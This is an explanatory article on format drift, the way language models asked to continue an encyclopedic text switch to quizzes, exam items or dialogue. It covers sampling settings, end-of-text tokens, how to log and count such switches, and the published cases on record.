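# Why language models asked to continue an encyclopedic text switch to questions and answers, and where to cut the continuation

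## What a model does when asked to continue an encyclopedia article

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. One way to test such a model is to give it the opening of a factual article, with no question or instruction, and let it carry on. The text it generates, called a continuation, may be more of the article, or it may turn partway through into a quiz, an exam paper or a conversation.

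Here is an invented example, in which an evaluator supplies only the title of an article on a fictional river:

> The Arvel is a river in the north of the country, 84 kilometres long. It rises on the slopes of Mount Tarn and flows east through two lakes before it reaches the sea. Salmon fishing supported the villages along its lower course until the 1950s. Question: Where does the river rise? Answer:

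The first three sentences are ordinary reference prose. The rest belongs in a school workbook, and nothing in the title called for it.

### Next-token prediction and sampling

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*). Each prediction therefore depends on both the supplied opening and everything the model has generated since, so if the model generates "Question:", that affects every later prediction.

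The random draw is called sampling, and evaluators control it with a few settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose that after the sentence about salmon the model gives 62% to "The", 30% to ending the document and 8% to "Question". A temperature of 1 leaves those figures unchanged, while 0.5 lowers the chance of "Question" to about 1% and 2 raises it to about 17%. A second setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches 90% and drops the rest. In the example, at a temperature of 1, "The" and the ending already make up 92%, so the quiz cannot start there. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used a temperature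 of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9 when they let sixteen models write freely from short openings on no particular topic. Changing either setting may change how often the same model produces a quiz.

### Predicting the kind of document

Developers first train a model on a huge, mixed collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the task as predicting what comes next, given the first part of a book, news article, piece of code or forum conversation. A paragraph about a river could come from an encyclopedia, but it could also open a reading exercise or a geography test, so a well-trained model must assign some probability to each.

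One can write this as a weighted average over kinds of document:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(kind | text) × P(next token | text, kind)

Suppose, again for illustration, that the river paragraph is 95% likely to come from a plain article and 5% likely to come from a worksheet, and that "Question" appears at this point in 40% of worksheets and almost no plain articles. The overall chance of "Question" is then about 2%. But a long continuation has many paragraph breaks, and a 2% chance at each of twenty breaks gives a one-in-three chance of at least one switch. Once "Question" appears, nearly all the probability moves to the worksheet, because plain articles almost never contain that label, and the most likely next thing is a question about the river. The formula describes the model's predictions and does not imply that the network stores a list of document kinds.

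There is experimental evidence that a token or two can change the kind of text a model writes. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first tokens of responses to mathematics problems by Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training data is public. When a response started with "Answer", the model wrote short answer lines, and its internal activity moved closer to its activity on short question-and-answer documents. The model wrote long worked reasoning when the response started with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", which is how most of the synthetic reasoning examples in its training data begin.

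The researchers then edited the training data to test whether it was the cause. In short question-and-answer documents, they replaced the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs with "Okay," and retrained the model from an intermediate point. "Okay" had previously introduced reasoning. When they supplied it to the retrained model, the model wrote a new question instead of solving the one in front of it, because questions had followed the word in training. Its accuracy fell from 38.3% to 0.2%.

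Two other results from the same experiments apply to articles only by analogy, because all the prompts were mathematical. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of a response, it had a lasting effect on the model's internal activity, but from the third paragraph on the effect was brief. Existing text seems to make a continuation somewhat less likely to change course, so a stray label deep in a long article need not change everything after it. In the second result, removing "okay" from the late training data cut the model's own probability of producing the word from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million, yet the word still triggered reasoning when someone supplied it. An evaluator can likewise measure how often "Question:" appears separately from what the model does after it.

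### Training stages, chat templates and the end of a document

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces a base model, which predicts the next token of a document and has not yet been tuned to act as an assistant. It can still answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a text that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", after which "Charles" is a very likely next word. But a base model may also add a second question or write both sides of a conversation, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes. These are reasonable continuations of many web pages, even though they are poor replies.

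Many developers now add a stage called midtraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining, that mixes general text with specialised material such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted data. *OctoThinker* (2025) also lists the use of large-scale synthetic data, meaning text that models wrote, among the purposes of midtraining. In both uses, midtraining is a late, short stage of pretraining on selected and often synthetic data.

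Developers name training stages differently, so an evaluator should look at what a stage contains more than what it is called. The final pretraining stage of Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, a small open model, runs from 10 trillion to 11.1 trillion tokens and adds instruction and reasoning datasets. The company uses "mid-training" only for a later stage. A base model may thus already have been trained on questions, instructions and answers.

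Developers then instruction-tune the base model by continuing to train it on requests paired with suitable responses. They wrap each message in fixed markers that show the model who is speaking, and the pattern of these markers is called the chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two chat models that were built on the same base model but use quite different markers. It also stresses that a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens, and that it may go on writing the user's message if the marker that opens the assistant's reply is missing.

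Inside a chat template, the opening of an article becomes a user message, and the model replies to it. Kwon and Zou found that a bare opening such as "Let's think step by step" often produced a short question about what the user wanted to think about. To get a strict continuation, the evaluator has to leave out the template, which puts an instruction-tuned model in a setting its tuning may have barely covered.

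The end-of-text token is a special token that marks the end of a document in the training data, and generation stops when the software samples it. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) treats stopping as a possible outcome at every step, so the length of a text depends on chance as much as its wording does. If the model gives this token too little probability, or the software blocks it, generation continues even after the article is finished.

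### Format drift

Format drift occurs when a single continuation changes from expository prose to questions and answers, exam items or dialogue. The switch point is the first position in the new format. In the river example, it is the start of the word "Question".

The drift takes three forms: reading-comprehension questions, free-standing exam questions, and dialogue turns. The river example shows the first form, questions about the passage just written that can be answered from it. Free-standing exam questions don't depend on the passage, so the river article might break off into a multiple-choice question about photosynthesis, with four lettered options. Kwon and Zou found a distinct cluster of multiple-choice exam questions in the output of the Qwen models, although their openings contained no passage to ask about. In the dialogue form, the text becomes an exchange with speaker labels,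 for instance between a user who asks for a shorter version of the river article and an assistant who provides it.

A continuation has drifted when the exposition stops and a different kind of document takes its place. A question mark alone is not drift, because an encyclopedia article may quote a question, and an article about an examination may print a sample item. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often encyclopedic continuations drift, so most of the available evidence comes from related behaviour.

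### Factual drift and repetition loops

The best-studied related problem is factual drift, in which the text keeps its encyclopedic form but becomes false. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Know When To Stop* with a set-up close to the river example. They gave Llama 2 70B a line announcing a Wikipedia article about a named person, let it write, and checked the facts in 500 of the resulting biographies. For each biography, they found the point that best separated true statements from false ones, then averaged the share of true statements before it and the share of false ones after it. A score of 1 means that every true statement came before every false one; a text with no clear order scores around 0.5. The biographies averaged 0.78. Their term, "semantic drift", also covers irrelevance and repetition.

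Newer evidence shows a milder decline. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found 94.5% of the facts supported at 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. Early mistakes caused few later ones. Accuracy fell mainly because the model ran out of facts it could reliably recall and moved on to less certain details. A model that has run out of material about a river may also be more likely to start a quiz, but that is a guess until someone measures both factual errors and switches to questions in the same texts.

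Repetition loops are easier to recognise. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a "tight loop", in which a model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches its length limit. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), such loops became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, then returned with models trained to reason at length. A run of quiz items can look like a loop because the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" repeat. Under Kwon and Zou's counting rule, output is a loop only if a phrase of at least ten characters occurs at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. Different questions under the same label do not meet that rule, but a quiz that asks one question over and over does, and an evaluator should record it as both drift and a loop.

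### Mode collapse and contamination

Mode collapse is a large loss of variety, in which a model puts most of its probability on a few outputs when many would be reasonable. It is a property of a set of samples, whereas format drift happens within a single sample. Drift can occur without collapse, as when a hundred continuations turn into a hundred different quizzes, and collapse can occur without drift, as when all hundred are near-copies of one good article.

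Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt coincide, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. That chance is 10% for ten equally likely continuations, and about 81% if one of the ten has 90% of the probability and the others share the rest. They then divide the model's figure by the figure for the human text it should resemble. A ratio above 1 means the model has collapsed to some degree, and a ratio below 1 means it is over-dispersed, or more varied than the people. Before any further training, three of the four models they tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey answers, while on programming solutions the four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

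*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B was about each next token. In its own chat replies, the model was almost certain, with a median entropy of 0.02 nats. On ordinary web text without a chat template, the median was 1.74 nats, roughly that of an even choice among six tokens. A lack of variety in a model's chat replies is therefore weak evidence of collapse when it continues an article.

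"Contamination" has two meanings. Instruction contamination means that the pretraining data contains question-and-answer, instruction or assistant text. Benchmark contamination means that the training data contains items from a test, which can inflate the model's score on that test. A worksheet about rivers in the pretraining data is instruction contamination. It is also benchmark contamination only if its questions appear in a test used to grade the model.

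### Four candidate causes

A continuation like the river example has four candidate explanations, and more than one may hold at once.

- The article had already ended, and the model went on to the sort of text that tends to follow a finished article.
- The pretraining data contained many passages of prose with questions and answers after them, and the model reproduced that pattern.
- Instruction tuning made questions and answers more probable, even in text with no chat template.
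- Mode collapse left the model with a few favoured outputs, and a quiz is one of them.

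## Recording the switch, and the cases on record

Testing these four explanations requires generating the same continuation again, or at least similar ones. That takes a written record, which is incomplete for most of the cases posted so far.

### What to log

Below is a full record for the continuation about the river Arvel. Every entry is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Full repository name and revision of an 8-billion-parameter base model; 16-bit weights |
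| Prompt | "Arvel (river)", then one line break and nothing more |
| Chat template | Off |
| Decoding | Temperature 1.0; top-p 0.9; no top-k limit; no repetition penalty; random seed 17 |
| Length limit | 1,024 new tokens |
| Why generation ended | Length limit; no end-of-text token |
| Raw output | The whole text, including special tokens |
| Switch point | Character 246, the "Q" of "Question" |
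| Samples | 100 from this prompt, of which 5 switched |

The record should name the exact checkpoint as well as the model family, because developers often publish a base model and several tuned versions under nearly the same name, and the text alone is a poor guide to which of them wrote it. Kwon and Zou trained a classifier to recognise the source of outputs from their sixteen models. On held-out texts, it identified the right family 80.4% of the time but the right model only 49.6% of the time. The record should also include the number format of the weights, because rounding them can shift the probabilities. The notes to the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page with sample outputs, are a good example. They include both checkpoint names and the fact that one of the two models ran in a 16-bit format instead of its native 8-bit one.

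The prompt has to be exact down to the last character. When Cheng and colleagues gave base models coding prompts ending with the marks that close a code block, the models often returned nothing. The researchers attribute this to such marks often appearing at the end of a document, and they removed the marks to get usable output. A stray blank line after an article's opening could plausibly matter in the same way.

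The record also has to include whether the chat template was on, because with the template on, a tuned model replies to an opening instead of continuing it. In the same study, tuned models given unfinished sentences in a chat template sometimes commented on the scene or offered to elaborate. Someone who saw only the output could mistake such a reply for an article that had switched to dialogue.

Decoding settings can create or remove a switch without any change to the model. In the earlier example, "Question" had an 8% chance of following the sentence about salmon. At a temperature of 0.1, which the University of New Mexico used, that chance falls to roughly one in a billion. Top-p can also prevent the article from ending. If "The" had 91% of the probability and the end-of-text token 6%, a top-p of 0.9 would exclude the end-of-text token, so the article could not stop there. Top-k, which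 keeps only the k most probable tokens, has the same effect whenever the end-of-text token is not among them.

A switch can be seen only if it occurs before the continuation reaches its length limit. In Kwon and Zou's data, the Qwen outputs that became repetitive did so after 6,314 characters on average, which is well over a thousand tokens of English. A 200-token limit, like the one in Microsoft's sample code for its small model Phi-2, would end the output long before that point.

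It also helps to know why generation ended. In sentence-completion tests by Cheng and colleagues, the base version of Qwen3-8B reached a 4,000-token limit in 3.1% of samples, and the tuned version never did. So base models usually stop by themselves, and a continuation that runs to the limit is worth checking.

Ordinary clean-up code destroys the evidence of whether the model finished or the software cut it off. For example, a user in a discussion of Phi-2 posted a function that keeps the text after the label "Output:" and deletes every end-of-text marker. That is sensible for an application, but an evaluator should save the raw output first and make a separate clean copy for reading.

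Marking the switch point requires deciding in advance how to treat transitional material. If the heading "Review questions" and then "1. Where does the river rise?" follow the river article, the switch point is the start of the heading, because the heading already belongs to the worksheet. The safest way to record the switch point is as a character position in the raw output, because different models divide the same text into different tokens.

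### Five switches in a hundred samples

Suppose that five of the hundred river continuations switch. The observed rate is 5%, but a second hundred would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way of putting a range around the underlying rate. If p is the observed share, n is the number of samples and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the range are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

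With p = 0.05 and n = 100, the range is 2.2% to 11.2%, so the model could be switching as rarely as once in about 46 continuations or as often as once in nine. If another model switched ten times in a hundred, its range would be 5.5% to 17.4%. The two ranges overlap, so the evaluator could not yet say that the second model switches more often. Fifty switches in a thousand continuations would narrow the first model's range to between 3.8% and 6.5%.

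For a single screenshot, n = 1 and p = 1, and the formula gives a range of 21% to 100%. Even that range is too precise, because the formula is valid only if the user decided beforehand to draw one sample and publish it whatever it contained. People post outputs because they are odd. If a model's true rate is 5%, someone who tries it twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one switch. The screenshot shows that a switch can happen under that user's settings, but it provides almost no information about how often.

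Small samples are just as weak as evidence when no continuation switches. Zero switches in three continuations is compatible with any switch rate up to 56%, and zero in a hundred is compatible with any rate up to 3.7%.

The formula also treats the samples as independent, which holds for repeated draws from one opening but not for a mixture of openings. A hundred continuations of the river article show only how often the model switches on that article. To learn about encyclopedia articles in general, the evaluator needs many openings and has to account for the similarity between samples from the same opening. Cheng and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of 100 prompts per task. To estimate their margin of error, they picked 100 prompts at random with replacement, kept all the samples belonging to each, recalculated the result, and did this 2,000 times. The same procedure would suit a test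 of format drift. If the evaluator draws ten samples from each of ten openings and all five switches come from one opening, the Wilson range is much too narrow for articles in general.

### Exam questions from openings with no topic

Kwon and Zou's collection of outputs, released in February 2026, is the largest that bears on format drift. It holds 16,000 continuations from each of sixteen models, 256,000 in all. Each continues one of 36 openings, picked at random, and runs to at most 4,096 tokens. The software used the sampling settings given earlier and no chat template.

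The two researchers wrote these openings to name no subject and set no task. There are six openings in each of six styles: conversational ("Actually,"), step-by-step reasoning ("Let's break this down."), statements ("I want to learn about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?"), bare punctuation, and expository prose. The expository openings, such as "This article presents" and "The findings demonstrate", are the closest in the study to the start of an encyclopedia entry, but they sound more like a research abstract and leave the topic to the model.

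Kwon and Zou then had a language model label each output with a discipline and a narrower topic. The subjects differed considerably between model families. Programming and mathematics made up just over half of the output of the GPT-OSS models, while literature was Llama's most frequent category, at 9.1%. Qwen stood out for the cluster of multiple-choice exam questions mentioned earlier, "complete with answer options". The cluster remained when the researchers mapped the texts with a different embedding model, the component that places similar texts near each other. In *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary from Together AI, where both work, they write that they had not expected "such a large fraction" of exam questions from Qwen.

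The size of the fraction is harder to establish, because neither the text of the paper nor the summary gives a percentage for the cluster, and the labels are a poor substitute. "Multiple-choice exam questions" is one of the topics within education, where Qwen's outputs are strongly concentrated. But the labelling model had instructions to name a field and a topic, not a format, so it could file a multiple-choice question about acids under chemistry. For example, one of the printed GPT-OSS samples works through what appears to be a problem from the USA Computing Olympiad, and its label is programming. A count of the education label would therefore probably miss many exam items.

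The study also gives each output a single subject label, so it doesn't record where a continuation switches format. One that opened as an abstract and ended as an exam would appear once, under whichever subject the labelling model identified as dominant.

The published results also don't connect the exam questions to the expository openings. Kwon and Zou compared the six styles by subject and found that expository openings led more often to medicine and biology, while mathematics and programming ranked at the top after conversational, step-by-step and punctuation openings. This comparison doesn't show which style produces the most exam items. One printed Qwen sample continues the expository opening "Evidence indicates that" with a claim about how to develop students' thinking skills, and the next sentence introduces a course module with tools for teachers. The printed passage contains no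 questions, but it shows a text changing from one kind of document to another, in this case from a research finding to teaching material.

The paper's appendix has two samples that clearly come from exams. One, translated from Chinese, explains why steel and iron wire are the correct answers to a question about hanging cables. The other repeats that the answer is "B. Temperature gradually decreases", with slightly different words before it each time. Kwon and Zou print these as examples of repetitive text and omit their openings, so either could have begun as prose or as a quiz.

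The paper gives figures for question-and-answer text only within repetitive output, which made up 6.8% of all samples and 10.3% of Qwen's. Kwon and Zou searched the repeated passages for phrases associated with giving an answer, such as "final answer is" and "correct answer is". They found them in 6.1% of Qwen's repetitive samples, 4.5% of Llama's, 0.3% of DeepSeek's and fewer than 0.01% of GPT-OSS's. For Qwen, that is about 0.6% of all its samples. This figure does not estimate the size of the exam cluster, because it leaves out quizzes that don't become repetitive.

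The same material contained dialogue. Polite closing phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive samples and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, compared with 0.6% of DeepSeek's. One DeepSeek sample was laid out as a data file in ShareGPT, a common format for storing chatbot conversations. It had two entries, a mathematics question labelled "human" and its solution labelled "gpt". The researchers could not tell whether the model had reproduced an item from its training data or made up a plausible one.

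All sixteen models had further training after pretraining. Eleven are instruction-tuned, four are reasoning models, and one, DeepSeek-V3.1, is a hybrid of the two. Leaving out the chat template does not undo the training that changed their weights, so Together AI is right about prompting but wrong about alignment when it describes the set-up as a glimpse of a model's habits "before alignment and prompting take over". The study includes no base models, but comparing the Qwen models with their base versions might show whether they already wrote exam questions before tuning.

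### Phi-2 and the text after the answer

An older case does involve a base model. Microsoft released Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, in 2023 without instruction tuning or training on human feedback. Microsoft warns on the model's documentation page, under the heading "Verbosity", that Phi-2 often adds irrelevant text and further responses after its first answer. The company attributes this to a training set made up mainly of textbooks.

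Developers rarely describe this kind of behaviour and name a cause. The cause Microsoft names is plausible, since textbooks do follow explanations with exercises, but Microsoft reports no experiment that tests it. The same page describes the training data as a mixture of filtered web pages and synthetic text generated by GPT-3.5, so "textbooks" presumably means text written like textbooks. Microsoft also recommends the model for question-and-answer, chat and code formats because of the nature of its training data, so Phi-2 may have learned questions and answers directly, and not only from end-of-chapter exercises.

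Users encountered the behaviour within weeks. *Phi-2 responses* (Watson, 2023), a Microsoft forum post from 19 December, includes a screenshot in which the model answers a question and then adds text that nobody had asked for. Watson asked whether this was normal. A Microsoft vendor replied the same day that it was, and repeated the warning about verbosity. The post confirms that the behaviour occurred outside Microsoft, but adds little else because it gives no decoding settings.

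A report from January 2024, *Irrelevant text generation while prompting*, is better documented. The user ad6398 asked Phi-2 to explain photosynthesis, first with greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token, and then with random sampling, using a top-p of 0.9 and three outputs. Both runs allowed 500 new tokens. Irrelevant text followed the explanation every time, even under greedy decoding, so random sampling alone cannot account for it.

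The record still has gaps because the outputs exist only as screenshots and the user calls the extra text irrelevant without saying whether it consisted of questions. The model ran with its weights compressed to 8 bits. Both runs used a repetition penalty of 1.15, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. After several paragraphs on photosynthesis, the penalty applies to the words the model needs to stay on the subject, so it may have encouraged a change of topic. Rerunning the model without the penalty would show whether it did.

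In the replies, one person noticed that the prompt began with "Instruction" where Microsoft's format has "Instruct", but ad6398 corrected this and got similar results. Another suggested that the Phi models did not stop because they had no instruction tuning. In that case the extra text could be of any kind, whereas training on textbooks, which is Microsoft's explanation, should produce exercises in particular. Full transcripts of the extra text would help to choose between the two explanations.

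### Base models that answer a request with more questions

Newer base models do something similar when they receive a request. Cheng and colleagues use the term "completion traps" for cases where a model treats an instruction as an unfinished document and adds to it. Their example asks for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, a pre-medical student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. Llama-3.1-8B continued with another question, about how Clara could decide what steps to take. The base version of Gemma-3-12B wrote marking instructions, which offered partial credit for good ideas and said that solutions would be judged on their creativity. Qwen3-8B wrote a line about attracting donors.

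Two of these three continuations could come from a school assignment, but so could the prompt, which tells the reader to come up with a solution to "the following real-world problem". The models continued the assignment rather than switching formats, much as a model given the start of an encyclopedia article should continue the article. Cheng and colleagues mention that base models often produced such continuations on story prompts, but they give no count, although they drew 100 samples for every prompt and could have provided one.

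In the University of New Mexico example, Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, was given the request "List three causes of World War I." in April 2026. The model produced part of a homework-help website, with a user who had asked the question, another who had answered it, identification numbers for both and timestamps five minutes apart. It also produced quiz sheets and "question cascades", in which it cycled through variations on one question. Ordinary chat interfaces suppressed this kind of output, so the model had to be run directly, with no chat template.

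They ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable next token, so the second and third runs may add little to the first. The result shows that a homework page was a highly probable continuation of that request, but not how often such pages would appear at a temperature of 1.0 or after a paragraph of history that contains no request.

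### How close the cases come

A case fully matches the behaviour if the prompt is the opening of a factual article with no request in it, the model first writes some expository prose, and it then switches to questions, exam items or dialogue. None of the published cases meets all three conditions.

| Case | Starting text | Prose before the change | What came next | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
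| Kwon and Zou, Qwen exam cluster | Openings with no topic or request | Not reported | Multiple-choice questions | Partial |
| Kwon and Zou, DeepSeek sample | Not reported | Not reported | A mathematics question and solution in a chat format | Distant |
| ad6398, Phi-2 | A request for an explanation | Yes | Irrelevant text of unstated kind | Partial |
| Watson, Phi-2 | A question | An answer | Extra text of unstated kind | Distant |
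| Cheng and colleagues, Llama and Gemma | A request worded like an assignment | None | Another question; marking instructions | Distant |
| University of New Mexico, Ministral | A request for a list | None | A homework-help page | Distant |

Each of the two partial cases leaves a different part of the switch unconfirmed. Qwen produced exam questions without any request, but it is unclear whether prose came before them. Phi-2 wrote a proper explanation and then switched to other text, but a user had asked for the explanation, and the new text may not have been questions.

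A closer match may already exist in the data that Kwon and Zou released. The software chose among the 36 openings at random, so about one sample in six should begin with an expository one. That makes roughly 42,700 texts, including some 18,700 from the seven Qwen models. An evaluator could search these texts for lettered answer options and labels such as "Question:", then read the hits to find those in which several sentences of prose come first. Each would have a known model, opening and decoding settings, and a switch point that anyone could check. The resulting rate would apply to tuned models and to openings that resemble abstracts, so it could not replace a test on real encyclopedia articles, but it would be the first published count of anything so close to format drift.

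## Checking whether the article had already ended

An encyclopedia entry on a minor river may be only three sentences long. If the software makes a model continue after it has written such an entry, the model has to add something, which could be a set of questions. Of the four candidate causes, this is the easiest to check because it requires only a second run with different settings, not access to the training data.

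### How a ban on stopping turns 4% into 40%

Suppose the river article has reached a natural end, and the model gives a 90% probability to the end-of-text token, 6% to tokens that would continue the article, and 4% to "Question". If the software samples from these probabilities without adjusting them, the text switches to questions and answers in one of every 25 continuations, on average.

Now the evaluator asks for at least 500 tokens. According to the documentation of MindNLP, a software library for language models, the software enforces such a minimum by setting the probability of the end-of-text token to zero until the text is long enough. The remaining probabilities must still add up to one, so the probability that the article continues is now 60% and the probability of a question is 40%, although the model itself has not changed.

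If e is the probability of the end-of-text token and q is the probability of a question, banning the token raises the chance of a question from q to q / (1 − e). In the middle of an article, where e might be 1%, a 4% chance rises only to 4.04%. The ban therefore has little effect until the article is finished, when e is high and the effect becomes large. If the chance of switching to a question is then 40% at each paragraph break, the chance that the model has switched is 64% after two breaks and 78% after three.

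The difference is larger with a top-p of 0.9. The end-of-text token reaches the 90% threshold by itself, so an unrestricted run would never produce a quiz at this point, while a run with that token banned would produce one 40% of the time.

The ban explains why the text continued, but not why it switched to questions. The model already assigned a question two-thirds the probability of another paragraph, and that ratio came from its training.

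vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has two settings that keep a model writing, and they may lead to different text. The first, `min_tokens`, blocks the end-of-text token until the output reaches a given length, as in the example. The second, `ignore_eos`, lets the model produce the token and then carries on regardless. The token stays in the context, where it marks the end of a document, so the next text may well look like the start of a new one. By default, vLLM also leaves special tokens out of the text it returns. A reader would see a river article followed directly by a quiz or a recipe, with no sign that the model had ended the article in between.

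Both settings are off by default. A large negative bias on the end-of-text token, or a list of permitted tokens that omits it, has the same effect as banning the token, so the evaluator should check for those too.

*Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) measured the effect of a ban in diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. With the token banned at every step, every output ran to the length limit. With the ban lifted for the final step only, 22.9% of outputs still lacked the token, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, was 14.0%. A milder method, which delayed the token without removing it from the model's predictions, scored 46.0%.

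### Models with a weak stop signal

Even when the software allows the end-of-text token, a model may give it too little probability. This problem is at least as old as GPT-2. *Semantics of the Unwritten* (2020) compared continuations from versions of GPT-2 trained with and without markers at the ends of paragraphs. In one example, the version trained without markers kept writing until it reached the maximum length.

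The simplest way to produce such a model is to leave the token out of the training data. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), the data for Pythia, a family of open base models, had no end-of-document token between documents. A user of the released data, markschoene, reported the same thing in *No EOD Tokens in EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled* after finding that the smallest token number in the data was 2, while the end-of-document token is number 0. The user concluded that the token never received a training update, which is true only of the token as an input. Ordinary training also lowers the score of every token that does not come next, so such a model probably learns to give the end-of-document token almost no probability anywhere.

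A model can also learn nothing from the token even when the data contains it. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) describe such a case at the Chinese company Baidu in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*. They continued pretraining an existing checkpoint on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Fifteen of sixteen benchmark scores rose, but the score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, fell from 47.27 to 25.14.

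To find out whether the model had become worse at reasoning, as it appeared, the researchers examined 5,545 BBH problems whose answers come from a fixed set of options. They compared the correct answer with the text that the evaluation software passed to the scorer. The new checkpoint began with the correct answer in 69.25% of cases, up from 50.39% for the old one. But it then added more text in 62.66% of those cases, compared with only 0.18% for the old checkpoint, and the scorer usually rejected the result. The new checkpoint's added text averaged 394 characters over all the cases it began correctly.

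About 60% of the additions began with a special token that marks the start of a web page in Baidu's training data. One response contained the correct answer, "Yes", followed immediately by a page from a forum for financial analysts about calculating expected returns.

Li and colleagues then checked the training pipeline. The end-of-text tokens were in the right places and made up 0.1% of all tokens. However, the training code excluded them from the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The tokens therefore appeared between documents in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them.

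The fix was to count the token in the loss again and repeat the training with everything else unchanged. The results for the three checkpoints were:

| Measure | Before continued pretraining | Token excluded from the loss | Token included |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |
| Text begins with the correct answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Extra text after a correct answer | 0.18% | 62.66% | 0.31% |

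The fix barely changed how often the model began with the correct answer, but it almost eliminated the text that followed. Only one thing differed between the two training runs, so this is strong evidence that the missing training signal caused the run-on text in this model. It is weaker evidence about quizzes, because the prompts were test questions and most of the added text was the start of a new web page. Different text might follow an encyclopedia article, and a model trained on many worksheets might start a worksheet instead.

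Later tuning can also weaken the stop signal. *TD-DPO* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, with direct preference optimisation, which trains it towards the better of two replies, for conversations about autism care. After the end of a reference reply, the end-of-text token was consistently less probable with direct preference optimisation than with supervised fine-tuning. An instruction-tuned model that keeps writing past the end of its reply may therefore have acquired the problem after pretraining.

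### Unrelated documents in one training sequence

Training hardware works most efficiently on sequences of equal length, but documents vary in length, so developers join them end to end and cut the result into equal pieces. This is called packing. A single training sequence may contain an article about a river, a recipe and half a forum thread.

*Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that with ordinary attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens, text in the recipe can draw on the river article before it. Pythia was trained this way, on sequences of 2,049 tokens with no end-of-document token, so a finished article ran straight into the next document.

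Newer pipelines often separate the documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sequences of about 16,000 tokens, with one end-of-text token at the true end of each document and a mask that limits attention to the current document. Beam's developers also exclude the first token of each new document from the loss. The model is therefore trained to predict where a document ends, but not how to begin another right after that token. If the software ignores the end-of-text token, Beam's training gives little indication of what the model will generate next.

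*Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes masks that block attention between documents as typical, but Trillion 7B's developers allowed attention between documents in different languages to help the model connect them.

Evidence suggests that masks blocking attention between documents improve models in general. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), such masks made a 1.6-billion-parameter model train 25% faster and considerably improved its benchmark results. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that masks lowered loss on ordinary data, although allowing attention between documents helped when they were related. These experiments measured overall performance, so they can't show whether packing makes a model switch from an article to a quiz.

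The subject of the quiz provides a clue. If a developer shuffles documents before packing them, the document after a river article could be about anything. A sudden question about photosynthesis fits that pattern, but an unrelated document would not include "Where does the river rise?" as a question about the Arvel. Questions about the passage point instead to text with questions attached, or to a ban on stopping that left questions as the most likely alternative. The clue is weaker if the developer grouped related documents together, as some researchers have done on purpose.

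### Outputs that run to the limit

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often twelve tuned models, ten open and two commercial, fail to stop. The prompts were random strings of 40 tokens, mostly an unreadable mixture of scripts, and an output counted as a failure when it reached 20,000 tokens.

Because some failures are rare, the researchers narrowed the search in stages. For GPT-OSS-20B, they found that the longest tenth of outputs exceeded 1,425 tokens. They then built a set of 1,000 prompts that all produced outputs at least that long, and 18.2% of those outputs reached 20,000 tokens. This gives an estimate that about 1.8% of all outputs, one-tenth of 18.2%, reach 20,000 tokens.

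On prompts from the same source, the estimates for the open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The estimate was about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting and 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest. In nearly every GPT-5.4 failure, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the model returned no visible text.

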